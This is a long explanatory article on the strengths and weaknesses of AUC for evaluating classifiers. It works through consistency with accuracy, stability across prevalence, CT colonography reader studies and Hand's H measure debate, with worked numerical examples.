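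These are the highest and lowest AUCs possible at 80% accuracy. Suppose the classes are equal in size, the threshold is in the middle of the list, and accuracy is r. A correctly classified positive always ranks above a correctly classified negative, and these pairs make up r² of all positive–negative pairs. A misclassified positive always ranks below a misclassified negative, and these pairs make up (1 − r)². In each remaining pair, both members are on the same side of the threshold and either can rank higher, so the AUC can be anything from r² to 1 − (1 − r)². At 60% accuracy the range is 0.36 to 0.84, which overlaps the range for 80%. A classifier with the order − − − + + − − + + + has only 60% accuracy but an AUC of 0.84, higher than that of Classifier 2.

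Since AUC and accuracy can disagree, Ling and colleagues asked how often they do. They defined two quantities over all pairs of possible orderings:

- Consistency is the share of pairs on which AUC and accuracy prefer the same ordering, out of all the pairs on which each has a preference.
- Discriminancy is the number of pairs on which AUC has a preference and accuracy is tied, divided by the number on which accuracy has a preference and AUC is tied.

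Ling and colleagues considered AUC the better measure if its consistency with accuracy was above 0.5 and its discriminancy was above 1. For ten items, the two measures gave the higher score to the same ordering in 19,742 pairs of orderings and to opposite orderings in 766, a consistency of 0.963. AUC separated 9,416 pairs that tied on accuracy, while accuracy separated 618 that tied on AUC, a discriminancy of 15.2. For sixteen items, consistency was 0.935 and discriminancy was 18.9. They then proved that AUC meets both criteria for any number of items, but only for classes of equal size and a threshold in the middle of the list.

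Higher discriminancy is useful only if the extra distinctions matter. Ling and colleagues observe that a person's weight can take many more values than their number of siblings but reveals nothing about how many siblings they have. The consistency result partly answers this concern, because when AUC and accuracy both differ between two orderings, they usually favour the same one. But the calculation counts every ordering equally, including those worse than chance, while real algorithms mostly produce fairly good orderings. A consistency of 0.94 is therefore not the probability that AUC and accuracy will favour the same one of two real algorithms.

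Comparing algorithms by AUC instead of accuracy changed one established conclusion. Earlier experiments had found naive Bayes and decision trees about equally accurate, but Ling and colleagues report from a companion study that naive Bayes had a significantly higher AUC.

### Stability when prevalence changes

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, later used a simulation to examine how much different measures change with prevalence. The data covered 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, of whom 45% reoffended. Li repeatedly replaced 30 randomly chosen people from one class with 30 from the other, which kept the sample size constant and produced 156 datasets with prevalences from about 8% to 83%. On each dataset, Li ranked five learning algorithms and a random guesser by 18 measures, using a threshold of 0.5 for all except AUC.

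For five of the measures, the table shows the variance of each algorithm's rank across the datasets. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Nearest neighbours | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
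| F1 score | 2.21 | 1.77 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Sensitivity | 3.39 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 3.73 |

AUC gave the most stable ranks for all five algorithms, and its values also changed little. For the random forest, AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.79, while sensitivity fell almost to zero at the lowest prevalence. Accuracy also ranked the algorithms fairly steadily, even though its value rose whenever either class became dominant.

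Li attributes the stability of AUC to its use of every threshold, and found that averaging the other measures over more thresholds usually made them more stable too. But sensitivity probably fell so far because each algorithm learned from the altered data. The prevalence of the test set cannot explain the fall, since sensitivity depends only on positives. When positives are rare, a model gives nearly everyone a low probability, and few cases reach the 0.5 threshold. The order of the cases changes much less, so AUC also changes much less. A threshold that moved with prevalence would probably have made sensitivity far more stable.

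When a model stays the same, we can establish AUC's stability without an experiment, as in the CT scan example. Prati and Johari (2026) explain in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUC is stable because, like sensitivity and specificity, it is an average within one class. AUC averages over the positives, and each positive contributes the share of negatives it outranks.

Li's results come from one dataset with seven predictors. Because Li enlarged each class by resampling, some people probably appeared in both the training and the test data, which favours algorithms that memorise cases. Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, found that AUC was the most robust to noise overall among five established ranking measures tested on synthetic and real data. The differences were small when there was little noise.

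AUC's stability under changing prevalence helps when comparing models. One group may test on data that are half positive and another on data that are 5% positive, and a measure that shifts with prevalence would make it hard to tell whether a difference came from the models or the data. But this stability does not show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on prevalence. The bank's fraud model would keep the same AUC if frauds fell from half of all payments to one in a thousand, but its precision would fall sharply. Stable ranks do not show usefulness either, since Li's random guesser came last under AUC every time.

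### When the threshold and costs are already fixed

If a team knows its threshold, its costs and the prevalence it will face, only performance under those conditions matters, as with the defibrillator. Ra has an AUC of 0.70, and the improved version of Rb, which recognises 25 negatives, has an AUC of 0.75. If a false alarm costs $4 and a miss costs $1, the best policy with Ra is to flag its top 20 cases, which leaves 30 misses and costs $30. Rb's top 75 cases contain two positives for each negative, so flagging three of them would, on average, save $2 in misses and cost $4 in false alarms. The best policy with Rb is therefore to flag nothing, which costs $50. Choosing by AUC would cost the team an extra $20 for every 100 cases. If the two costs were swapped, Rb would cost $25 and Ra $50.

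Accuracy can be the right measure when a model will be used at one chosen threshold. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and the test data have the same prevalence as the cases the model will be used on, the expected harm is proportional to the error rate, so the most accurate model at that threshold also has the lowest expected harm.

Few teams know their costs exactly. Provost and Fawcett note that the amount of fraud changes from month to month and that staffing affects the cost of investigating it. But a rough range may be enough to choose a model. If negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250, the lines of equal expected cost on the ROC graph have slopes between 0.2 and 0.5. If one model is best across that range, the team can ignore the rest of the graph. AUC is easiest to defend when the team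 can't estimate even a range, though the statistician David Hand objects that it weighs errors differently for each model.

AUC also depends on which class counts as positive, and that choice is sometimes arbitrary. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, discuss programs that examine two variables, X and Y, and decide which one causes the other. A score above zero means that X causes Y, and a score below zero means the reverse. Whoever prepares the data can swap the names of the variables in any pair, which reverses both the correct answer and the sign of the score.

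Suppose a program gives three pairs scores of 1, 2 and −3, and only the second answer is wrong. The first pair is the only positive and outranks one of the two negatives, so the AUC is 0.5. Swapping the names in the first and third pairs changes the scores to −1, 2 and 3. The third pair is now the only positive and outranks both negatives, so the AUC is 1. The program's answers are the same in substance, and its accuracy is two thirds in both cases. Brogueira and Figueiredo propose a measure for such problems that accounts for how confident each answer is, as AUC does, but does not change when the names are swapped.

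## Colon polyp readings where sensitivity and specificity served better than AUC

CT colonography is a scan of the large bowel in which radiologists look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. If they report a polyp, the patient then has a colonoscopy, so in ordinary practice the result is yes or no. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, describe a trial in which radiologists also gave graded scores, which the statisticians needed to calculate an AUC.

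The trial tested computer-assisted detection, software that points out possible polyps to the radiologist. Ten radiologists each read the scans of the same 107 patients with and without the software, two months apart. An expert panel that also had the colonoscopy reports judged that 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not. The radiologists reported whether each patient had polyps and gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100. The researchers used AUC because the US Food and Drug Administration strongly favoured it for licensing this kind of software.

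### Five readers with conflicting results

Across the ten readers, the change in AUC had no clear relationship with the change in the number of patients diagnosed correctly. Mallett and colleagues examined five readers in detail. They chose the five that best illustrated the problems, so these readers are not a typical sample. The table gives the effect of the software on each, with sensitivity and specificity in percentage points:

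| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | Rose, one of the largest gains |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | Fell |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | Fell |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | Fell |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | Rose |

With the software, reader 3 identified about 13 more of the 60 patients with polyps and wrongly flagged about 5 more of the 47 without, yet reader 3's AUC fell. Reader 1 had one of the largest rises in AUC, despite identifying no more patients with polyps and wrongly flagging about 2 fewer without them.

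Whether reader 3 improved depends on how harmful missed polyps and false alarms are. If 10% of the people screened had polyps, reader 3's changes would find 22 more patients and cause 99 more false alarms per 1,000 people, or 4.5 false alarms for each extra patient. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, cite a survey in which patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more bowel cancer. A polyp is less serious than a cancer, but reader 3 would also cause far fewer false alarms for each extra patient found.

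### Patients without a score

The radiologists were told to give scores of 25 or more to polyps they were confident about, and 1 to 24 to irregularities that were probably something else. But a normal colon contains too many irregularities to score. The radiologists scored only what they took to be polyps, usually with high confidence, and gave no score to most patients they considered clear. The statisticians gave these patients a score of zero to keep them in the analysis.

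These zeros differ in kind from the radiologists' other scores, because a score of 60 refers to one place in the colon and a zero refers to the whole colon. A patient whose polyp the radiologist missed gets the same zero as a patient with an obviously healthy bowel. A zero also cannot fall, so the scores would not change if better images made a radiologist more certain that a healthy colon was healthy.

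Mallett and colleagues calculate that only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients, depending on the reader, contributed to the ROC curve. This slightly overstates the problem, because patients who scored zero still count in the sensitivity and the false positive rate. But their identical scores give no information about how to rank them against each other.

The scores the radiologists did give are also hard to interpret. Larger polyps tended to receive higher scores, so a score may have reflected the polyp's size as well as the radiologist's certainty that it was there. Halligan and colleagues describe earlier research in which radiologists gave "high confidence" ten different meanings, including that the image was good and that the finding was familiar. Gur, Rockette and Bandos (2007), in *Binary and non binary detection tasks*, argue that this is typical when a radiologist either sees an abnormality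 or doesn't. Confidence is then usually above 89% or below 11%, and any finer grades may reflect how subtle the abnormality looks.

### Fitted curves beyond the data

Each reader's scores had two peaks, one at zero and another among the suspected polyps. Mallett and colleagues compare them to rainfall records, which combine dry days with varying amounts of rain on wet days. Meteorologists often model whether it rains separately from how much. The binormal model, which assumes two bell curves, fits such scores badly because no rescaling can separate patients who have the same score. A fitting program can treat the zeros as the lowest band of a hidden continuous scale, but it must infer the order within that band from the few patients outside it.

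Three methods gave the following AUCs for readings without the software. The Wilcoxon method counts pairs without fitting a curve. The other two are computer programs that fit different versions of the binormal model.

| Reader | Wilcoxon | DBM MRMC | PROPROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculated | not calculated | 1 |
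| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

Reader 2's AUC was mediocre by one method and outstanding by another. Reader 5's was worse than chance in one program and better than chance in the other. Reader 4 had no false positives, so one program could not fit a curve and the other gave a perfect AUC of 1. Yet reader 4 must have missed at least 13% of the patients with polyps when reading without the software, because sensitivity was 13 points higher with it. By comparison, Mallett and colleagues put the usual difference in AUC between two tests in published studies at about 0.07.

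As with the 109 head scans, most of the area lies to the right of the last observed point before the corner. How much this matters depends on the sensitivity at that point. If the point has false positive rate f and sensitivity s, the rest of the curve must lie between s and 1. The area under a straight line to the corner can therefore be wrong by at most:

(1 − f) × (1 − s) / 2

For the head scans, the possible error in the AUC is 0.017. An invented polyp reader flags half of the 60 patients with polyps and wrongly flags two of the 47 without, which was the median number of false positives in readings without the software. This reader's last point is at a false positive rate of 0.043 and a sensitivity of 0.5. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.73, close to the Wilcoxon figures for readers 1, 2 and 3, but the possible error is 0.24, so the data are compatible with any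 AUC from 0.49 to 0.97.

Nearly half of this reader's positive–negative pairs are ties at zero. To reach the AUC of 0.922 or 0.952 from the curves fitted for reader 2, the reader would have to rank 90% or 97% of the tied pairs correctly. The data don't show whether a reader could do that, because the reader recorded nothing about the patients in those pairs.

Fitted curves can also depend heavily on a few patients. With the software, reader 4 had two false positives, scored 40 and 50, and the fitted AUC was 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96, and when they changed them to 20 and 70, it was 0.92. The AUC should not improve when a radiologist becomes more confident in two mistakes. Counting pairs avoids this problem, because raising the score of a patient without polyps can never increase the Wilcoxon AUC. Two of the 47 patients without polyps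 also account for only 4% of the pairs, so changing their scores could not move the Wilcoxon AUC by more than 0.043.

Readers of published studies often cannot check for these problems. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed 51 studies in which several radiologists read the same cases, in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. Only 3 studies described how the confidence scores were distributed, and only 6 stated that the radiologists had practised using the scale. Thirty printed a curve, but only 4 of these showed the data points beneath it. The reviewers considered extrapolation unreasonable when there were no points in the right-hand quarter of the plot, which was the case for 2 of the 4. The 109 head scans have no points there either, so their sensitivity at the last point is a better guide than their AUC, despite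 the AUC's small uncertainty. Mallett, Halligan and Altman also worked on the review, so it is not independent evidence against AUC, but its counts are straightforward.

### The AUC of a yes/no output

If a radiologist reports only yes or no, the ROC curve has a single point between the corners. Let its false positive rate be f and its sensitivity s. The area consists of a triangle to the left of the point and a trapezoid to the right:

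AUC = f × s / 2 + (1 − f) × (1 + s) / 2 = (1 + s − f) / 2

Since 1 − f is the specificity, this is:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The AUC of a yes/no test is its balanced accuracy, so it contains less information than sensitivity and specificity reported separately. It also varies with the threshold used to separate yes from no. Splitting the head scan ratings at 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives AUCs of 0.755, 0.787, 0.819 and 0.806, while the full set of ratings gives 0.893. Comparing the AUCs of a yes/no test and a graded test therefore tends to favour the graded test, even if both would lead to the same decisions.

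By the same formula, the changes in sensitivity and specificity in the polyp trial's yes/no reports would raise AUC by 0.020, 0.030, 0.055, 0.045 and 0.065 for readers 1 to 5. The falls in AUC that the trial found for readers 2, 3 and 4 must therefore come from the confidence scores or from the curves that the programs fitted to them.

### The case for collecting ratings

These faults concern how the researchers obtained the scores and drew the curves, and better methods might avoid them. *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, part of an online textbook on observer studies, recommends asking readers, for every case, whether the patient has the disease and whether their confidence in that answer is low, medium or high. Together, the two answers form a six-point scale from a confident no to a confident yes.

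In the polyp trial, this method would have divided the zeros into three grades and produced points further to the right on the curve. It would also have kept the yes/no decision identifiable as an operating point. The chapter says that pair counting always gives an area and that newer models can fit curves even when there are no false positives. It advises against 0 to 100 scales because people can reliably distinguish only about six levels of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone. But radiologists must still say how sure they are that a colon is clear, and Mallett and colleagues doubt that such scores would have much relevance to clinical practice.

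Another defence of AUC is that the software may only have lowered the readers' thresholds. If reader 2's two pairs of sensitivity and specificity lie on the same ROC curve, the software did not improve that reader's ability to tell patients apart. Two pairs cannot settle this, because many different curves pass through or near them. *The Importance of ROC Data*, a letter to the editor about breast imaging, makes this point and also warns that doctors may use different thresholds in a study than in later practice. Mallett and colleagues reply that a lower threshold can still help patients. A microscope also changes the threshold at which a doctor can detect abnormal cells, and that change is accepted as relevant.

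The best evidence for AUC here concerns whether laboratory results hold up in the clinic. *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit* compares 20 breast imaging studies, some in the laboratory and some in clinical use, that tested a new method against an old one. For each measure, the table gives the probability of seeing differences between studies at least as large as these if the true ratio of new to old were the same in all of them:

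| Comparison | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital against film mammography | 0.17 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Ultrasound added to mammography | 0.003 | below 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| Tomosynthesis added to mammography | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.87 |

The ratio of AUCs was much more consistent between studies than the ratio of false positive rates, probably because readers' thresholds vary between settings. A sensitivity gain like reader 3's might therefore be larger or smaller in a real clinic. But a high probability may only mean that a measure is too imprecise to show differences. None of the five clinical studies of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray technique, reported an AUC, so the comparison uses estimated AUCs for them.

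### Yes/no decisions and ratings in mammography

Several experiments have asked the same radiologists for both yes/no decisions and graded ratings. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine radiologists read 155 mammograms, decide whether to recall each woman, and rate each case from 0 to 100. They measured how far each reader's yes/no point lay above or below the ROC curve from that reader's ratings. Four readers did better with the ratings, four did better with yes or no, and one had a point exactly on the curve. The average vertical distance was 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.063. On average, the ratings and the decisions showed similar ability, which suggests that radiologists can grade their suspicion of a mammogram without distorting their judgement.

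Despite this agreement, the two methods may rank readers differently. In *Agreement of the order of overall performance levels under different reading paradigms* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues compared nine radiologists by their rating AUC and by the average of their sensitivity and specificity. The correlation was 0.43 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.73). Nine readers are too few for a firm estimate, but some disagreement is to be expected, because two readers with the same ROC curve can have different averages if one has a poorly placed threshold.

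The letter on ROC data responds to an experiment in which eight radiologists read 77 breast examinations with mammography alone and with tomosynthesis added. Tomosynthesis raised their average AUC by 0.07 when calculated from 0 to 100 ratings, and by 0.12 when calculated from yes/no decisions. The yes/no gain was larger because tomosynthesis improved the readers' operating point as well as their ranking of examinations. Their average false positive rate fell from 0.25 to 0.10, while sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Some of that extra gain might disappear if radiologists in the clinic used different thresholds.

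### When a graded score supports an AUC

For AUC to add much to sensitivity and specificity, the scores need to distinguish between items that receive the same decision. The ratings of the 109 head scans do, since they give a higher AUC than any yes/no split. The invented polyp reader's yes/no reports give an AUC of 0.729, which would rise only to 0.739 even if the reader's scores ranked every flagged patient with polyps above both false positives. An AUC from those scores therefore adds almost nothing to sensitivity and specificity, and a fitted AUC well above it depends largely on assumptions about patients whom the reader never graded.

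The scores must also measure the same thing for every item, including those that seem clearly negative. A researcher can check this by looking at how the scores are distributed and how many are missing. The choice of curve matters little if several methods give similar AUCs, but sensitivity and specificity are safer if the AUCs differ by more than the gap between the tests being compared, as they did for reader 2.

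Halligan and colleagues accept that AUC is useful early in assessing a test, especially one that needs no subjective interpretation. For tests ready for clinical use, they prefer net benefit, which explicitly weighs missed cases against false alarms. AUC suits a blood sugar test better than it suited the polyp scores, because the laboratory measures every patient on the same scale before anyone decides who has diabetes.

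## Hand's objection that AUC weighs errors differently for each model

The polyp readings gave unreliable AUCs because the radiologists' scores were unsuitable. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand raised an objection that applies even when the scores are sound. He argued that comparing models by AUC amounts to weighing misses against false alarms differently for each model. He called this incoherent and proposed a replacement, the H measure.

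### Credit scoring and the Gini coefficient

A lender's scorecard gives each applicant a score that rises with the risk of default, so the positives are applicants who would default. Lenders usually report the scorecard's AUC as a Gini coefficient:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The Gini coefficient is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a Gini of 0.50, and the CT reader's AUC of 0.893 corresponds to a Gini of 0.786. The two numbers always rank models in the same order, so any objection to one applies to the other. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) report in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate…* that the Gini coefficient was the most widely used measure of scorecards in retail banking in the UK and the EU.

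A measure that needs no threshold appeals to lenders because they rarely know the exact costs of their errors. A lender loses part of the loan when it accepts someone who defaults, and loses the interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Hand notes that the ratio of these costs is likely to depend on future economic conditions. A lender that can't name one ratio could still average a scorecard's losses over a range of plausible ratios. Hand showed that AUC corresponds to an average of this kind, but the model's scores determine how much weight each ratio gets.

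### From costs to AUC

Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the two costs added together. At c = 0.5 the errors are equally bad, and at c = 0.1 a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 2, the expected cost formula from the comparison of learning algorithms becomes:

loss = 2 × [c × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)]

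With this scaling, the loss at c = 0.5 is simply the error rate.

To find the best threshold for each c, suppose that a fraction q of the applicants with a particular score would default. Leaving out the factor of 2, refusing one of them costs c × (1 − q) on average, and accepting one costs (1 − c) × q. Refusing is cheaper when q is greater than c, so the best threshold is the score at which q equals c. Each score is therefore the best threshold for one cost share. This assumes that q always rises with the score. Where it does not, Hand replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull.

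Now pick an item at random from the whole data set, use its score as the threshold, and record the loss at the cost share for which that threshold is best. Repeat this for every item and average the losses. An item whose score corresponds to c has a probability c of being positive, so averaging c × false positive rate over all items gives the prevalence multiplied by the average false positive rate at the positives' scores. The false positive rate at a positive's score is the share of negatives that outrank it, and its average is 1 − AUC. By the same reasoning, (1 − c) × (1 − sensitivity) averages to (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC). The two halves of the loss are therefore equal, and their sum is:

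average loss = 4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)

Hand scales the costs to add up to 1, so his formula has a 2 in place of the 4.

Prevalence is the same for every model tested on the same data, so the model with the highest AUC also has the lowest average loss. But the average weights each cost share by the share of items the model places at that level of risk, and another model will spread the same items differently.

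The 109 CT scans show these weights in real data. The share of abnormal scans at each rating is the cost share for which that rating is the borderline:

| Rating | Scans | Share abnormal, and so cost share | Weight in the average | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 0.943 | 32% | 0.053 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.500 | 20% | 0.183 |
| 2 or 3 | 16 | 0.250 | 15% | 0.156 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.083 | 33% | 0.089 |

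The weighted average of the losses is 0.106, and the formula gives the same figure from the AUC of 0.893. Nearly a third of the weight falls on a cost share of 0.943, at which a false alarm is 16.5 times as bad as a miss. Few doctors looking for brain disease would take that view. This cost share gets so much weight only because the reader gave 35 of the 109 scans a 5, and it would get less if the reader had given fewer 5s.

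### Two models with different implied costs

Consider two invented models tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. In both, the scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The means of the two classes are 1 apart in the weaker model and 3 apart in the stronger one. At a distance x above the midpoint between the means, the chance that an item is positive is:

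q = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap × x))

For the weaker model, q reaches 0.9 at 2.2 standard deviations above the midpoint, where there are few items. For the stronger model, it reaches 0.9 at only 0.73, and most items lie further out than that. The table shows where the weight falls for each model:

| Cost share c | Meaning | Means 1 apart (AUC 0.76) | Means 3 apart (AUC 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Neither error more than twice as bad | 46% | 6% |
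| 0.1 to 0.9 | Neither error more than nine times as bad | 95% | 21% |
| Below 0.01 or above 0.99 | One error more than 99 times as bad | under 0.01% | 49% |

The weaker model's AUC is equivalent to an average loss for users who think the two errors are of broadly similar importance. For the stronger model, nearly half of the weight goes to users who think one error is at least 99 times as bad as the other. The two models might be scoring the same loan applicants for the same lender. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers. He argues that the relative harm of the two errors is a property of the problem, so it can't change with the choice of model.

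AUC still picks the right model in this example. The stronger model's ROC curve dominates the weaker one's, so the stronger model would rank higher under any set of weights. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when the curves cross, as they often do between real models.

Hand compares two logistic regressions fitted to a small set of bank customers with good or bad outcomes. One used personal details, such as age and number of children, and the other used financial details, such as mortgage balance and spending on loans. The financial model had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the personal model had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). The two measures can therefore disagree, but the example is poor evidence that the disagreement would cost a bank money, because neither model is much better than guessing and the difference in H is tiny.

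### The H measure

The H measure also averages the lowest loss at each cost share, but it applies the same weights to every model. Hand first considered weighting all values of c equally, but rejected this because extreme cost ratios would count as much as moderate ones. He chose the Beta(2,2) distribution, which makes the weight at c proportional to c × (1 − c). The weight peaks at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. About 94% of it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, close to the figure for the weaker of the two invented models.

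The average loss is then put on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 − (average loss with the model) / (average loss without it)

Without the model, the best a user can do at each cost share is to flag everyone or no one, whichever gives the lower loss. H is the share of that loss that the model removes. For the CT reader, Beta(2,2) gives an H of about 0.55, so the ratings remove a little over half of the loss. The same reader has an AUC of 0.89 and a Gini of 0.79, but the three numbers are not comparable.

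Hand admits that Beta(2,2) is an arbitrary choice. He recommends that researchers who know something about the relative severity of the two errors use a distribution that reflects it, and also report the standard Beta(2,2) version so that others can compare results. For example, if a miss is probably the worse error, they could use Beta(2,4), which peaks at c = 0.25.

The standard version soon proved awkward for rare positives. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) report in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* that one researcher who contacted them had a prevalence of 2.4% and another had 0.032%. When positives are this rare, weights centred on equal costs mean that flagging no one adds almost no loss, a fault accuracy shares. Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new standard, Beta(1 + prevalence, 2 − prevalence), which peaks at a cost share equal to the prevalence. If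 there are 1,000 honest payments for each fraud, it gives the greatest weight to the case where missing a fraud is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They consider this reasonable for card fraud, where a false alarm may cost little more than a phone call and a missed fraud could cost thousands of dollars.

However, the peak is a poor guide to the whole distribution. In the bank example, where prevalence is 1%, the new standard is Beta(1.01, 1.99). It peaks at 0.01, but its mean is 0.34, and about four fifths of its weight lies above 0.1, where a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers who think misses are far worse need a narrower distribution, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos provide a parameter for this. Their paper also says the new standard is the same as Beta(2,2) when the classes are of equal size, but the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter. An H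 value is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which weights they used.

### A reply in defence of AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's derivation but not his conclusion. They point out that his objection doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking, because the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative has the same meaning for every model and its definition doesn't involve misclassification costs.

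Flach and colleagues also defend AUC as a measure of classification. Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this assumption too optimistic, because many users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. They propose a calculation in which the threshold is unrelated to the costs. Every cost share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item.

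Since c is 0.5 on average, the average loss at any threshold is just its error rate. To find the average error rate, choose one item at random to set the threshold and another to be classified. If they belong to different classes, the second item falls on the wrong side when the pair is in the wrong order, which happens in a share 1 − AUC of such pairs. If they belong to the same class, it falls on the wrong side half of the time, however good the model is. The average loss is therefore:

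average loss = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC) + [prevalence² + (1 − prevalence)²] / 2

The second term depends only on prevalence, so a higher AUC always means a lower loss, and the cost weights and the rule for choosing thresholds are the same for every model. With equal classes, the formula simplifies to (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. Even a perfect ranking then has a loss of 0.25, because a randomly placed threshold makes many of its decisions wrong. The two invented models have losses of 0.37 and 0.26, compared with 0.24 and 0.02 under Hand's formula, which uses the best thresholds. So Flach and colleagues defend AUC by assuming that users choose thresholds in a way that loses much of the benefit of a good model.

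*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) later extended this approach to other measures, matching each to a way of setting the threshold. If all costs are equally likely, the average loss corresponds to the error rate when the threshold is fixed, to AUC when the threshold is set by the share of items to flag, and to the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) when the threshold equals the cost share.

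### What each side holds constant

Hand and Anagnostopoulos answered in their 2013 paper that the incoherence does not depend on costs at all. They first convert every model's scores to probabilities, so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of being positive whichever model produced it. They then calculate the average accuracy when the threshold is the score of a random item:

average accuracy = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × AUC + [prevalence² + (1 − prevalence)²] / 2

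This is exactly 1 minus the loss calculated by Flach and colleagues, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether the thresholds are the same for every model. Anyone can use a random item's score as the threshold for any model, which satisfies Flach and colleagues. But this rule gives the same threshold different probabilities for different models. Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider it irrational to expect a threshold of 0.9 to be likely with logistic regression and very unlikely with a random forest.

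Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the rule makes sense in one situation. If a hospital or a fraud team can investigate only a certain share of cases, it flags the highest-scoring ones up to that share, and the probability at the cut-off will differ between models. Choosing a random item's score as the threshold treats every share as equally likely, so AUC is coherent in this case. They still think AUC is inappropriate here, because few screening programmes are as likely to investigate nearly everyone as hardly anyone.

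Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows the difference with ten loan applicants, of whom five would repay. Here the repayers are the positives. From the highest score to the lowest, with R for an applicant who would repay and D for one who would default, two models produce these orders:

- Model A: R D R R R D R D D D
- Model B: R R R D D D R D R D

Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72. But B is better for a lender with money for only three loans, because A's top three applicants include a defaulter and B's do not. A's advantage comes from lower down the list, where this lender makes no loans. With unlimited money, no lender using A would stop at three, because the fourth applicant would repay. AUC still gives approval of exactly three applicants the same weight for both models. This is reasonable if an outside limit sets the number of loans, but not if the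 lender stops when the next loan is no longer worthwhile.

Whether Hand's objection applies therefore depends on whether a user who changes models would keep the same risk threshold or flag the same number of cases. A lender that refuses anyone with more than a 5% risk of default keeps the same threshold, so the objection fully applies. It does not apply to a bank's fraud team that checks fifty payments a day whichever model it uses. But that team doesn't need AUC, because it can count the frauds among the fifty payments each model scores highest. AUC is best suited to a team that will check a fixed number of cases but does not yet know how many.

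Flach and colleagues also criticise the H measure itself. Drummond and Holte had already proposed the cost curve, which plots a model's lowest loss against a quantity that combines costs and prevalence. The H measure is the rescaled area under that curve, with two changes that Flach and colleagues consider no better justified than the original. It uses Beta(2,2) instead of equal weights, and it varies with prevalence, which Hand regards as necessary because the loss itself does. Hand's view seems right for a lender choosing a scorecard for its own customers, because the lender will bear losses at its own prevalence. The dependence on prevalence is a drawback when comparing results between studies with different prevalences, and AUC is easier to interpret there.

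### Use of the H measure since 2009

The H measure has not displaced AUC. Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated in 2013 that more than 6,000 papers a year used AUC. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure and AUC the second most common at ICML, a machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. AUC was the most common at CHIL, a conference on health.

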